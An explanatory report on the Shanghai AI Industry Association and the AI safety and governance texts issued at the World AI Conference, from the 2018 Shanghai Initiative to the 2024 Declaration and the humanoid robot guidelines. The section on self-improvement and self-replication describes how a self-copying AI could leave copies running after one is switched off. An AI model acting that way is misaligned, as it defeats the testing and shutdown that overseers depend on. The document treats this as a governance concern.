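# The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association and the AI safety and governance texts issued at the World AI Conference

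## What is the Shanghai AI Industry Association, and what has it signed at WAIC?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual technology fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. According to the news site Sixth Tone, several national ministries and the city government founded it in 2018 to connect AI companies, researchers and developers. Chinese bodies have since used it to publish texts on AI safety and governance: the Shanghai Initiative of 2018 and 2019, the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. In July 2026, a treaty founded an intergovernmental organisation based in the city. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会, "the Association"), a trade body of AI companies, is one of several local organisations active around the conference. The part it could have played in these texts depends on what it is and, above all, when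 it was founded.

WAIC is a state event. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) lists ten hosts for the 2025 edition: the city government, four national ministries (foreign affairs, education, science and technology, and industry and information technology), the National Development and Reform Commission, the regulator of state-owned companies, the Cyberspace Administration, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. In 2024 the organisers attached a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance to the conference. The Information Office's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) reports that vice mayor Chen Jie presented that year's preparations with a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, in attendance. Chen presented the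 preparations again in July 2026, as Tang (2026) reported in *超300款产品全球首发！2026世界人工智能大会即将在上海举行*. In 2025 the presenter was Zhang Ying, director of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (the Economy Commission), the city department in charge of AI industry policy.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, meaning the prevention of accidental harm, and security, meaning protection against attackers, crime or threats to the state. Translators have to choose one, and their choices vary. The word appears twice in one sentence in Article 3 of the humanoid robot guidelines discussed below, and the English version has "security" the first time and "safety" the second. In Article 18, the translators turned 社会安全, roughly public safety, into "social security", which most English readers will take to mean a pension system. So an English text about AI "security" may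 well be about accidents, and two English versions that look different may be translations of the same Chinese text.

### A trade body founded in 2020

The Association was launched on 11 July 2020, at the third WAIC, according to a profile on Fudan University's *Partners* page. The Association probably supplied the profile itself, since the text uses "we" at one point. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020), a *China Daily* article, covered the launch the same day, along with that of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because the Association was founded about ten months after the 2019 conference, it cannot have issued or signed the Shanghai Initiative of 2018 and 2019. People and companies that joined it later might have contributed to those texts, but that would need separate evidence.

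The Association is a non-profit body that companies join voluntarily. According to the Fudan profile, its members include Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba; the AI specialists SenseTime and iFlytek; and large users of AI such as Bank of China, Shanghai Electric and a hospital group. It has four specialist committees, on the metaverse, finance, medicine and intelligent robots, and two working committees, on standards and talent. Much of its work is typical of a trade body, such as industry research, investment promotion and international exchange.

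The Association's secretary-general is Zhong Junhao. As of October 2025, Zhong was also secretary-general of the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, the city's official standards committee for the field, according to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Speaker of Round-Table I* (2025). The two bodies are close. The Fudan profile credits the Association with setting up and operating the city's standardisation committees.

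The profile also calls the Association the "Secretariat" of WAIC and says it shares in overall planning and coordination, focusing on the closing ceremony, international participation, competition awards and talent. The city's 2025 briefing neither confirms nor contradicts this. The Association is not among the ten hosts, and the people who spoke to reporters came from ministries, the city and district governments and a company, Donghao Lansheng Group. Most likely, the Association does organisational work for a conference hosted by others, which is quite different from drafting a declaration.

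### Two other bodies with similar names

The Shanghai AI Development Alliance is the easier one to confuse with the Association, because both have been abbreviated to SAIA. Twenty-two organisations, including Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, Microsoft's Shanghai research arm and the engineering group ABB, launched the Alliance in April 2019 under the guidance of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (the Economy Commission). *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟*, from the city's state-assets regulator, Shanghai SASAC, calls the Alliance SAIA, as does the Economy Commission's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance held the first chairmen meeting* (2019). China Services Info's *AI alliance formed as city readies for future* (2019) uses SAA instead. An English source from 2019 that mentions "SAIA" is therefore about the Alliance.

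The Alliance held its first council meeting on 2 July 2019, with 55 organisations on the council and more than a hundred ordinary members, according to Shanghai SASAC's *上海人工智能发展联盟揭牌成立*. Shanghai SASAC's *AI Gala点亮黄浦江畔，全球人工智能精英汇聚上海滩！* describes a WAIC gala on 30 August 2019 at which the Alliance presented the conference's top award and announced committees for finance, medicine and education.

The Association looks much like a successor to the Alliance, but the only evidence is their similarity, and a recent Shanghai Municipal Government document still lists them as separate organisations. The Association uses the Alliance's three watchwords (empowerment, innovation, cooperation), has committees for finance and medicine, is preparing one for education, and, like the Alliance, works on the conference awards.

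The same document lists a third organisation, the Shanghai AI Technology Association (SAITA). It dates from July 2019, according to the Minhang District Government's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association* (2023). Shine's *AI body to share resources* reports that SAITA has over 300 member companies from Shanghai and neighbouring cities and a base in the suburban district of Qingpu. The cloud company UCloud helped found both SAITA and the Alliance, so overlapping membership does not show which organisation did what.

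### Group standards and the 2022 city regulation

The Association's main tool is the group standard, which under Chinese law is a voluntary technical standard issued by an association rather than the state. The Association's 43-article trial rules, the *上海市人工智能行业协会团体标准管理办法*, set out the procedure. Anyone may propose a standard, including outside organisations and individuals. The proposer submits a draft and a funding plan, and the proposal form has a line for at least three supporting organisations. The secretariat then brings in members and experts to judge whether the standard is necessary and feasible, and announces the project so that others can object.

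At least two organisations draft the standard, each contributing no more than three people to the drafting group. The group normally has twelve months, or six on a fast track. Public comment normally lasts at least thirty days. The secretariat then convenes and chairs a review panel, and the draft passes if at least three quarters of the panel vote for it. The secretariat examines the file again, the secretary-general approves it, and the Association publishes the standard under a number beginning T/SAIAS. A further review should follow within three years, at which the Association confirms, revises or withdraws the standard.

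Almost anyone can propose a standard, but the membership as a whole never votes on it. The secretariat screens proposals, picks the panel and checks the result, and the secretary-general makes the final decision. Adoption is voluntary for members and others, and the rules contain no penalty for a company that ignores a standard. The Association keeps some commercial control, because anyone who wants to offer training, testing or certification based on its standards needs its authorisation. It also encourages turning its standards into national or industry ones when conditions are right, which could give a Shanghai text influence outside the city.

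City law supports this work. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) took effect on 1 October 2022. Article 8 requires "the AI business association" and similar organisations to protect their members' lawful interests, promote research, compile statistics, write standards and "strengthen self-regulation of the sector". Self-regulation (自律, which official translations often render as "self-discipline") means rules that an industry adopts for itself and follows voluntarily. The regulation does not name the Association, but the phrase "the AI business association" fits it. Fudan's profile claims the Association helped bring the regulation about.

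Later articles contain more specific jobs for industry bodies:

- a recommended catalogue of algorithm models, and guidelines on algorithm innovation and cooperation (Article 16);
- group standards, which may carry an "AI Shanghai Standard" logo if a third party finds them advanced by domestic and international measure (Article 37);
- standards for grading the intelligence of robots and testing the safety of their applications (Article 42);
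- methods for evaluating how AI applications perform (Article 49), and guidelines for valuing AI assets in the Pudong district (Article 50).

The Economy Commission is involved in nearly all of this. Article 6 puts it in charge of the sector, and under Articles 16 and 37 it guides industry bodies in their work on catalogues and standards. This supervisory role is the best-documented tie between the Commission and the Association.

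Under this law, industry bodies measure, classify and recommend, but they have no power to keep a dangerous product off the market. Article 65 subjects high-risk AI products and services to a list and a compliance review, under procedures that the city government is to write. Low- and medium-risk ones get lighter treatment, with disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. Article 66 gives the lead on ethical guidelines to an expert committee, which the city had set up by July 2025. Article 67's prohibitions on discriminatory services and on products that endanger users apply directly to companies.

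A safety pledge by the Association alone is harder to find. The Fudan profile mentions "rule of law, ethical, and safety initiatives and reports" but gives no titles. The clearest safety text bearing the Association's name is one it signed with four others in 2024.

### The Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance

Lawyers were mainly responsible for that text. The *人形机器人治理导则* (Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance) came out at the World AI Conference Rule of Law Forum on 6 July 2024. According to NetEase's *议程|2024世界人工智能大会法治论坛*, the president of the Shanghai Law Society chaired the opening, and a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court and a senior national prosecutor gave addresses. The Law Society heads the list of co-signatories, followed by the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, the Association, the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee and a research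 base of the Shanghai courts in Jiading district. No commercial robot maker signed. The Association and the standards committee had the same secretary-general by October 2025, so the list is a little less broad than it looks.

The 30 articles fall into six chapters. The first two (Articles 1 to 9) contain aims and principles. Robots should respect human life, dignity and freedom, and people should be able to understand and control what the algorithms decide. The third chapter, the longest with seven articles, is about growth. The signatories urge more investment, common technical standards, protection of intellectual property and a worldwide partnership programme for the industry. The fourth chapter has six articles on risk. Users should have training, data processing should follow the law, and robots should carry out tasks by rules set in advance, without changing the goal or the method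 on their own. The fifth chapter, on global governance, covers safety checks from design to scrapping, as well as public education that includes a warning against users' emotional dependence on robots. The two closing articles cover revision and signature.

Under Article 22, the most concrete, developers should build in a risk-warning procedure and a "background" interrupt, a way to stop the robot remotely. The Chinese and English versions differ on when this applies. In the Chinese, it applies when the robot is breaking the law or ethical norms, or may be about to, and its user cannot control it. In the English, either loss of control or a potential violation is enough, so the duty is wider. On the most natural reading of the Chinese, the developer, not the user, controls the interrupt. This provides a backstop when the user has lost control, but it also means that a manufacturer keeps remote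 power over a machine in somebody's home, and the article does not specify who may use that power or with what safeguards. It sets no response time or test and does not describe the state an interrupted robot should end up in, so an engineer could not certify a product against it as it stands.

Article 26 provides for a *Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report* to be published regularly, with channels for the public to comment and take part in oversight. It doesn't specify who will write the report or how often it will come out. No report under that title appears to have been published, although the signatories could have published something similar under another name.

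Under Article 30, any institution in the world that researches, makes, uses or governs humanoid robots can sign the Guidelines, and signatories carry them out voluntarily. There is no monitoring body and no procedure for dealing with signatories that fall short. Existing law still applies, and Article 17 refers developers, makers, sellers and users to it.

The Guidelines briefly drew attention abroad, mostly in the trade press and mostly secondhand. OODA Loop's *China's laws of robotics* (2024) presented them as China's first governance guidelines for humanoid robots. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* called them the first ever, and named only four of the five signatories. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, makes the narrower and probably safer claim that they were the first governance text for humanoid robots issued for open signature.

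In *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development*, Oitzman (2024) noted a resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics but was more interested in what the guidelines lacked. At that time, no official safety standard for humanoid robots existed anywhere. Every customer therefore had to carry out a risk assessment before putting one to work, and the American robot Digit, already working in a warehouse, operated with no people nearby. A measurable standard would help such customers much more than principles about dignity, and a group at the engineering body IEEE, which included Oitzman, had begun to look for gaps in the standards.

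Yang Qingfeng, a technology ethics scholar interviewed for the same *Xinmin Weekly* article, raises a different concern. Yang wants firm value alignment in a humanoid robot's basic ethical settings, but would leave the robot room to evolve and to learn without supervision, and rejects the idea that it is purely a tool. Yang was not commenting on the Guidelines clause by clause, but this view is in tension with Article 19, which bars a robot from changing its task or method without permission. A robot that learns new methods by itself is at least a hard case under that rule, and the Guidelines include no way to decide it.

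Technical standards have since moved to the national level. In early 2026 a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a six-part standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), according to China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026). Work on global guidelines for embodied AI in industry began at WAIC on 17 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

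### The national safety commitments

National bodies launched their own voluntary text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at WAIC 2025. It grew out of commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a national body separate from the similarly named Shanghai association. The companies undertook to organise themselves for safety, to look for serious faults in their own models by deliberately attacking them, and to be open about what the models can do.

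Neither text has legal force. But the people who signed the national commitments run the companies that train the models, so an outsider can at least ask DeepSeek or Huawei whether it did the testing it promised. The five institutions behind the robot guidelines mostly made promises on behalf of others. The Association's members include robot and AI companies, but its signature does not commit them, and Article 30 leaves each company to sign for itself.

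### Zhong Junhao on AI agents

By 2026, the pressing issue for the Association's members was software that acts on its own. GMT8 Press' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association* (2026) summarizes comments Zhong made to the newspaper *Securities Times* in late March, during a developers' conference in Shanghai. Zhong was discussing the fashion for "raising lobsters", Chinese slang for running a personal AI agent, which comes from the lobster emblem of the open-source program OpenClaw. Zhong saw the trend as a sign that AI was becoming a productive force in its own right, and described the industry as "exploring while advancing".

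On regulation, Zhong cited a Chinese proverb about a person who stops eating for fear of choking, and said one should neither do that nor ignore the risks. Zhong would combine existing network security rules with safeguards inside the large models, and standardise the industry step by step. Two years earlier, the Association had signed a text under which robot developers must be able to interrupt their machines. The interview summary contains no similar proposal for AI agents.

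## What did the Shanghai Initiative of 2018 and 2019 ask of AI developers, and who issued it?

The earliest safety text from WAIC, the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, predates the Association by almost two years. On 18 September 2018, *China Daily* reported in *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) that industry experts and academicians had pledged to uphold security in AI after the Initiative was released on the sidelines of the first conference. WAIC had opened the day before with a letter from President Xi Jinping about the opportunities of AI and the new issues it raised, according to the Economy Commission's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018).

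On 2 July 2019, about eight weeks before that year's conference, an initiative with nearly the same name came out in Shanghai at the founding of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee (the Expert Committee). The city's Economy Commission reported the founding in *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019).

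### One text or two?

The two are probably the same text issued twice, perhaps with changes. The best Chinese evidence is an August 2019 white paper on AI and data security, *人工智能数据安全白皮书*, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The white paper gives the title as 人工智能安全发展上海倡议, literally "Shanghai Initiative on the Safe Development of AI". Because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", the English titles of 2018 and 2019 could both be translations of this one. CAICT's survey of Chinese AI ethics texts runs up to July 2019 and contains only one Shanghai Initiative, dated September 2018. If the July text had been new, the researchers would have had reason to add it, though they may have missed it.

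The contents also match. The *China Daily* report by He mentions an orientation to the future, clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use. All five are among the eight aims of July 2019, in the same order.

The Economy Commission, however, called the July text the first initiative document since the Expert Committee's founding and did not mention 2018. This is weak evidence that the text was new, because a new committee can adopt an old text. Comparing the full Chinese wording of the two versions would settle whether the July text was new, but neither version seems to be widely available.

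### The eight aims

The Economy Commission listed the aims by name only. The 2018 coverage supplies the content of several, and other Chinese texts from the summer of 2019 make the rest easier to guess. Assuming that the two versions are the same, the aims come to roughly this:

- Facing the future: critical processes such as machines' self-improvement and self-replication need risk assessment and security oversight.
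- Putting people first: neither report has any detail. A draft industry pledge of June 2019 has an article on the same theme, under which AI should respect human freedom and dignity and should not weaken or replace humanity's position.
- Clear responsibilities: for each kind of application, there should be a way, based on law and ethical norms, to work out who is responsible for security and how they share the burden.
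- Privacy protection: AI must not advance at the cost of users' privacy, and their data must be secure.
- Fair algorithms: again there is only the name, but the usual concern at the time was discrimination caused by biased data or design.
- Transparent supervision: the English could mean that regulators should work openly or that they should be able to see into the algorithms. WAIC's legal guidelines of August 2019 use the same phrase in response to "black box" algorithms, which favours the second reading.
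- Peaceful use: the military abuse of AI must not threaten global peace and stability.
- Open cooperation: no detail is on record. Yang Peng, a security manager at Tencent, told *China Daily* that countries should coordinate technical standards and responses, but this was Yang's own view.

The English report garbled the technical side of the privacy aim. In He's account, AI must not undermine privacy, data security "and technology roadmaps". According to CAICT's summary of the Chinese text, legislators should strengthen data protection law, and the field should widen its range of technical approaches. The August 2019 guidelines connect the second request to privacy. Mainstream AI learned from vast quantities of data, and the drafters wanted policy to support methods that need less, which would give companies less reason to collect it.

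Developers could have acted on some of this alone, for instance by securing data or assessing a system's risks before release. Much of the rest, such as how the law should divide responsibility for an accident, depended on legislators and regulators.

### Self-improvement, self-replication and military misuse

The most unusual part of the Initiative is its call for oversight of self-improvement and self-replication, either of which could defeat ordinary testing. A self-improving system would change its own code or training to become more capable, and after enough changes it would no longer be the system that the testers examined. A self-replicating system would copy itself onto other machines, so switching off one copy may leave others running.

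The 2018 text, as reported, did not call for a ban. The report gives no definition, which matters because much ordinary machine learning involves a program that adjusts itself to new data. It is also unclear who should carry out the assessment, or what a developer should do if the result is bad. A company could therefore have endorsed the clause in 2018 without changing anything it did.

The idea was already circulating internationally in the Asilomar AI Principles, which nearly four thousand people had signed since January 2017. The principles call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively. The drafters in Shanghai may have borrowed from them, since the Economy Commission said that the 2019 text drew on the consensus in China and abroad. In October 2019, a group under TC260, China's national information security standards committee,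 also raised the possibility of algorithmic "self-improvement" in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. The theme returned at WAIC in 2025 and 2026.

The passage on military misuse is vaguer. It opposes the "abuse" of AI in military fields, which leaves room for military uses that a government considers legitimate. The Asilomar principles are more specific and warn against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the experts and companies at WAIC had little say over weapons policy, and the report lists no steps for civilian developers to take, such as refusing certain customers.

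Even so, both passages went beyond the national texts of mid-2019. The eight principles that a national expert committee published that June, available from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cover many of the same topics, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and international cooperation. They call for research on the risks of more advanced AI but do not mention self-improvement, self-replication or military use. The draft industry pledge of the same month, in DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019), does not mention these three subjects either. However, the pledge is stronger on human control, because its signatories would ensure that people can supervise a system and promptly take over from it.

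### Who issued it?

No issuing body is on record for 2018. He attributed the pledge to "industry experts and academicians". CAICT classed the Initiative as an industry text rather than a company or national one.

The issuer is clearer for 2019, because the headline of the Economy Commission's report names the Expert Committee. But the Commission's chairman, Wu Jincheng, presided over the meeting, and Chen Mingbo, deputy secretary-general of the city government, spoke at it. The Commission also described the text as a declaration by Shanghai to the country and the world, a large claim for an advisory panel's opening statement. The city provided a platform for the Initiative, whose authority came from the experts. It remains unknown who wrote the text.

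The Expert Committee's director was He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its deputy director was Jiang Changjun, president of Donghua University in Shanghai. The other members came from universities, research institutes and companies. The secretariat, which handled daily business, was at the Shanghai Cyber Network Security Industry Innovation Research Institute. That choice suggests the city saw AI safety partly as an extension of cybersecurity.

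The city formed the Expert Committee out of its strategic advisory committee on AI. Xu Kuangdi, a former vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, led the advisory committee, according to the Economy Commission's *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019). Chen assigned the new committee long-term planning, the evaluation of major projects, security practice in important applications and research on frontier topics. This role did not include the power to inspect a company or stop a product.

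The Committee's first project was a worldwide call for case studies and papers on security in the AI industry. He Jifeng invited companies, universities, research institutes and international organisations to contribute, with results due at WAIC 2019. The project could have been more useful than the Initiative, since a case study has to show how someone dealt with a particular risk. It is unclear whether the results came out as planned, and there seems to be no public record of later work by the Committee.

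The parent committee stayed active. Its experts met the city's Party secretary, Li Qiang, on 28 August 2019, the day before WAIC opened, according to the Economy Commission's *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019). They met again in February 2022 with a vice mayor, according to the Economy Commission's *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022). The safety committee may have been absorbed back into the parent committee, or may have stopped meeting.

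### The Security and Rule of Law Guidelines

A longer text, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)*, followed on 30 August 2019. It names no authors and ends with the names of two WAIC events, a security summit and the Rule of Law Forum, where the humanoid robot guidelines came out in 2024. The Shanghai Law Society, which led the signatories of those guidelines, had sent its vice-president Shi Weidong to the founding of the Expert Committee in July 2019. Lawyers from the Society could therefore plausibly have drafted the 2019 text, but no direct evidence connects them to it.

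The drafters planned to concentrate on a few issues each year. For 2019 they chose five, and proposed legal remedies for each.

| Area | Harms | Main legal remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Technical flaws, biased design, decisions that even developers cannot fully explain | Testing of important applications; a legal requirement to design explainable systems; supervision by government and by companies themselves |
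| Data | Loss of privacy, theft and tampering, poor or contaminated training data | Stricter legislation and enforcement; rules graded by the sensitivity of the data; shared, high-quality training databases |
| Intellectual property | Copying of algorithms, unclear ownership of data and of works made with AI | Wider patent protection; clearer data ownership; protection for AI works that count as original |
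| Work and income | Unemployment, including among professionals; shortages of new skills; inequality | Assessment of job risks; help for threatened occupations; education; redistribution |
| Liability | Many possible culprits, and harm that is hard to trace to one of them | Liability shared according to fault; insurance for unforeseeable harm |

This is much closer to a programme for legislation than the Initiative is, and it is less purely about safety. Stronger patents and clearer rights in data protect companies' investments, and there is little reason to call weak patent protection a "security" risk. The data remedies are also in tension, since they include both tighter control of personal information and more exchange of data between public bodies and companies.

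The liability proposals are the most developed. The drafters treated AI products as tools and ruled out legal personhood for them "in this age of weak artificial intelligence". Designers, producers, operators and users are responsible in proportion to their fault, and a hacker who causes harm is liable for it. If technical limits made a danger impossible to predict early in development, insurance or a similar mechanism should spread the cost.

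This scheme depends on someone being able to establish fault, which is difficult when the system is a black box. If the developers cannot explain why a system acted as it did, an injured user has little chance of showing that they were careless. Insurance covers only dangers that nobody could have predicted, so a victim might still go uncompensated if the danger was foreseeable but fault cannot be proved. The drafters could have closed this gap by making producers liable without proof of fault or by requiring them to show that they had taken care, but they proposed neither. They foresaw harm from future systems with "self-learning" and "self-awareness", but the rule that AI is a tool applies to the weak AI of the day, and the text contains no separate rule for anything stronger.

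### Little attention abroad

Few people outside China seem to have noticed either text. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) includes a timeline of statements on AI ethics, with entries for Baidu, Google and the Beijing principles of May 2019. For September 2018 it lists a guide from IBM, not the Shanghai Initiative. *China Daily*'s 2018 report quoted a United Nations official, Irakli Beridze, who welcomed China's openness to cooperation against the misuse of AI, but he was commenting on Xi's letter rather than endorsing the Initiative.

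DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published English versions of both national texts, the draft pledge and the principles, on 17 June 2019. The translation of the principles was titled *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*. No comparable translation of the Shanghai Initiative appears to exist. Foreign analysts had good reason to start with the national texts, which were available in full and came from bodies with a claim to speak for the whole country.

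The Guidelines did get a full translation, dated 15 January 2020, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The Guidelines came out during WAIC, not just before it opened as CSET's introduction says, because the opening ceremony took place on 29 August. A photograph in He's *Shanghai introduces AI investment consortium* (2020) confirms that date. They seem to have appeared only in Chinese, as an image inside an article on the state news portal Guangming Wang, a format that search engines and translation software of the time handled badly.

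Attention in China was also limited. CAICT judged in August 2019 that the country's ethical norms on AI and data security had not yet produced a social consensus, partly because most were recent and partly because public attitudes to data protection varied widely.

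## What does the 2024 Shanghai Declaration say, and how was it received?

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance had a much bigger launch than the texts of 2018 and 2019. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released it on 4 July 2024 at the opening of WAIC. Premier Li Qiang addressed about 1,000 people at the same ceremony, according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It was the first WAIC to double as a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and China held a ministerial roundtable there with more than thirty countries. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 15 forums on safety and governance among the 107 at the 2024 conference, up from 10 of 133 in 2023, in its yearly review *AI Safety in China* (2025).

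The Declaration builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on all countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the Initiative as partly an alternative to the American approach, which includes export controls. China nonetheless signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023.

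The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), repeats some of the Initiative's phrases word for word. It mostly uses "safety" where the Initiative uses "security", but the Chinese word is the same, and other differences between the texts matter more.

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI always stays under it | People should supervise the AI tools used against AI risks |
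| Military AI | Countries should be prudent and responsible | No mention |
| Open-source AI | Countries should share AI on open-source terms | No mention |
| Barriers | Opposition to monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Avoid technical barriers" |
| International body | Support for UN talks on a new institution | A global "mechanism", with the UN as main channel |
| Industry self-regulation | No mention | Encouragement |

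### Development and national rights

The section on development comes first and is the longest, with seven paragraphs compared with five on safety. The Shanghai Declaration calls for joint research on AI for medicine, farming, transport and other fields, and for early use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining. Countries would share research resources, transfer technology, build good datasets together and train more specialists. They would also monitor and soften AI's effect on employment.

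The same part of the Shanghai Declaration calls for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in developing and using AI, and for an end to technical barriers. It names no country, but the call to end barriers is very likely aimed at the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. A Xinhua commentary on the conference quoted the passage just after condemning "small yard, high fence", a phrase for tight controls around a narrow set of technologies.

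The Declaration also supports each country's right to write AI rules to suit its own conditions. It says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey the laws there and respect its social system, religion and values. A Chinese company would therefore follow European law in Europe, and an American company would follow Chinese law, including the content controls, in China. Apart from a reference to "applicable international law", the Declaration sets no outside standard for judging what a government does with AI at home.

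### The safety part

The safety part of the Declaration first calls for more data protection rules and for different countries' rules to work together, presumably so that personal information stays protected when it crosses a border. It also calls for reliable AI that people can review, monitor and trace. On an ordinary reading, this means somebody should be able to examine a system before use, watch what it does afterwards and work back from a harmful result to its cause. The Declaration defines none of these three terms, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others, since a developer could keep perfect logs of a model that nobody understands.

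The English version of the declaration makes "human decision-making and supervision" a condition only on using AI to prevent AI risks, for instance using a program to screen another model's output. The preamble lists controllability among the aims, but the declaration sets no general duty to keep AI under human control. Chinese officials went further in speeches. Li had called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, said at WAIC that AI must always have human oversight.

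The Declaration encourages countries to set up testing by level of risk, with stricter checks for systems that could do more harm, along with ethical review of science and technology, "in light of their national conditions". It does not define risk levels or specify who should test, when, or what happens to a system that fails. In *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧*, an article in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* (2024), Yao Xu of Fudan University listed the grading of AI risks among the matters still in dispute. Zhang Xin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, added that it was still unclear how to assign responsibility for harm.

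Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, told a WAIC forum on 5 July that risk-based governance had its limits and that China was pursuing a values-based strategy, according to the forum's host, Concordia AI (2024).

Besides laws and testing, the Declaration encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", presumably because an industry can revise its own rules faster than a legislature can revise a statute. This passage is the closest to the Association's work. Shanghai's 2022 regulation gives AI business associations the task of strengthening self-regulation, but the Declaration does not assign that task to any particular body.

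The rest of the part covers misuse: hacking, malware, disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion, theft of personal data, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime. It does not mention AI that improves or copies itself, the subject that made the 2018 Initiative unusual. Experts at WAIC were still interested in that subject. Yang Yaodong, of Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance, raised both dangers at the same 5 July forum.

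The Shanghai Declaration gives companies little to measure their compliance against. It sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test result, above which a model needs extra safeguards. It also sets no deadlines, gives no duties to named developers, and makes nobody responsible for checking. Most diplomatic declarations are like this, including Bletchley. In May 2024, however, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, with a follow-up summit in Paris as the deadline.

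China also had stricter rules at home. Developers of public chatbots and image generators had to register them and give regulators access before release, and Concordia AI's review counted 238 registrations in 2024. The checks mainly covered content and other domestic concerns, but the procedure shows that the Chinese government knew how to make testing a condition of release. It did not put such a requirement into an international text, perhaps because doing so would have contradicted the principle that each country makes its own rules.

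### The UN, public participation and social well-being

The third part, on the governance system, describes the UN as the "main channel" and supports a larger voice for developing countries. Almost every country belongs to the UN, whereas the host of a summit like Bletchley chooses who attends. China had also just won support there for its resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 1 July, with more than 140 co-sponsors, as China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reported.

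The Initiative's line about a new institution is the more ambitious of the two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with extinction risk from AI, quotes it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In practice, the most useful item in the Declaration's third part may be the modest proposal that countries and professional institutes share how they test, certify and regulate AI. Officials could start on that without a treaty.

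In its second-to-last part, the Declaration promises to include the public in decisions about AI through consultations and surveys, and to teach people about the technology and its dangers. The drafters do not appear to have consulted the public on the Declaration itself. The last part recommends using AI for environmental protection, energy management, healthcare, education and elderly care.

### Who is "we"?

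The Declaration repeatedly uses the phrase "We agree" but lists no signatories. Accounts of who issued it differ. The foreign ministry attributed it to the conference and *China Daily* to the city, while Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) treated it as China's. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), a report in the Shanghai newspaper Shine, described it as representing the country's stance.

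These versions are compatible if the central government approved the text and the city then released it at the conference they hosted together. This is the most likely explanation, because much of the wording comes from the Initiative and the premier was present. It is still an inference, since the drafters' names are not public and there is no record of a vote. The foreign guests, including the president of Brazil's supreme court and the head of the UN's industrial development agency, did not become parties to the declaration just by attending.

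No known account mentions the Association having a role in the declaration. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality named nine co-hosts for the 2024 conference (eight national bodies and the city government), and the Association was not one of them. It may have helped run the event, and it signed the humanoid robot guidelines two days after the declaration.

### The West Bund Dialogue

Another initiative from the same period, the West Bund Dialogue, is much clearer about who is behind it. The Dialogue is a network for discussing AI safety and governance, named after a riverside district of Shanghai. Its founding text lists seven initiators: Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Xuhui district government, the Internet Society of China, the China Internet Governance Forum, a Tsinghua University research centre and a state broadcasting laboratory. Another 22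 organisations, mostly university departments, joined as co-initiators.

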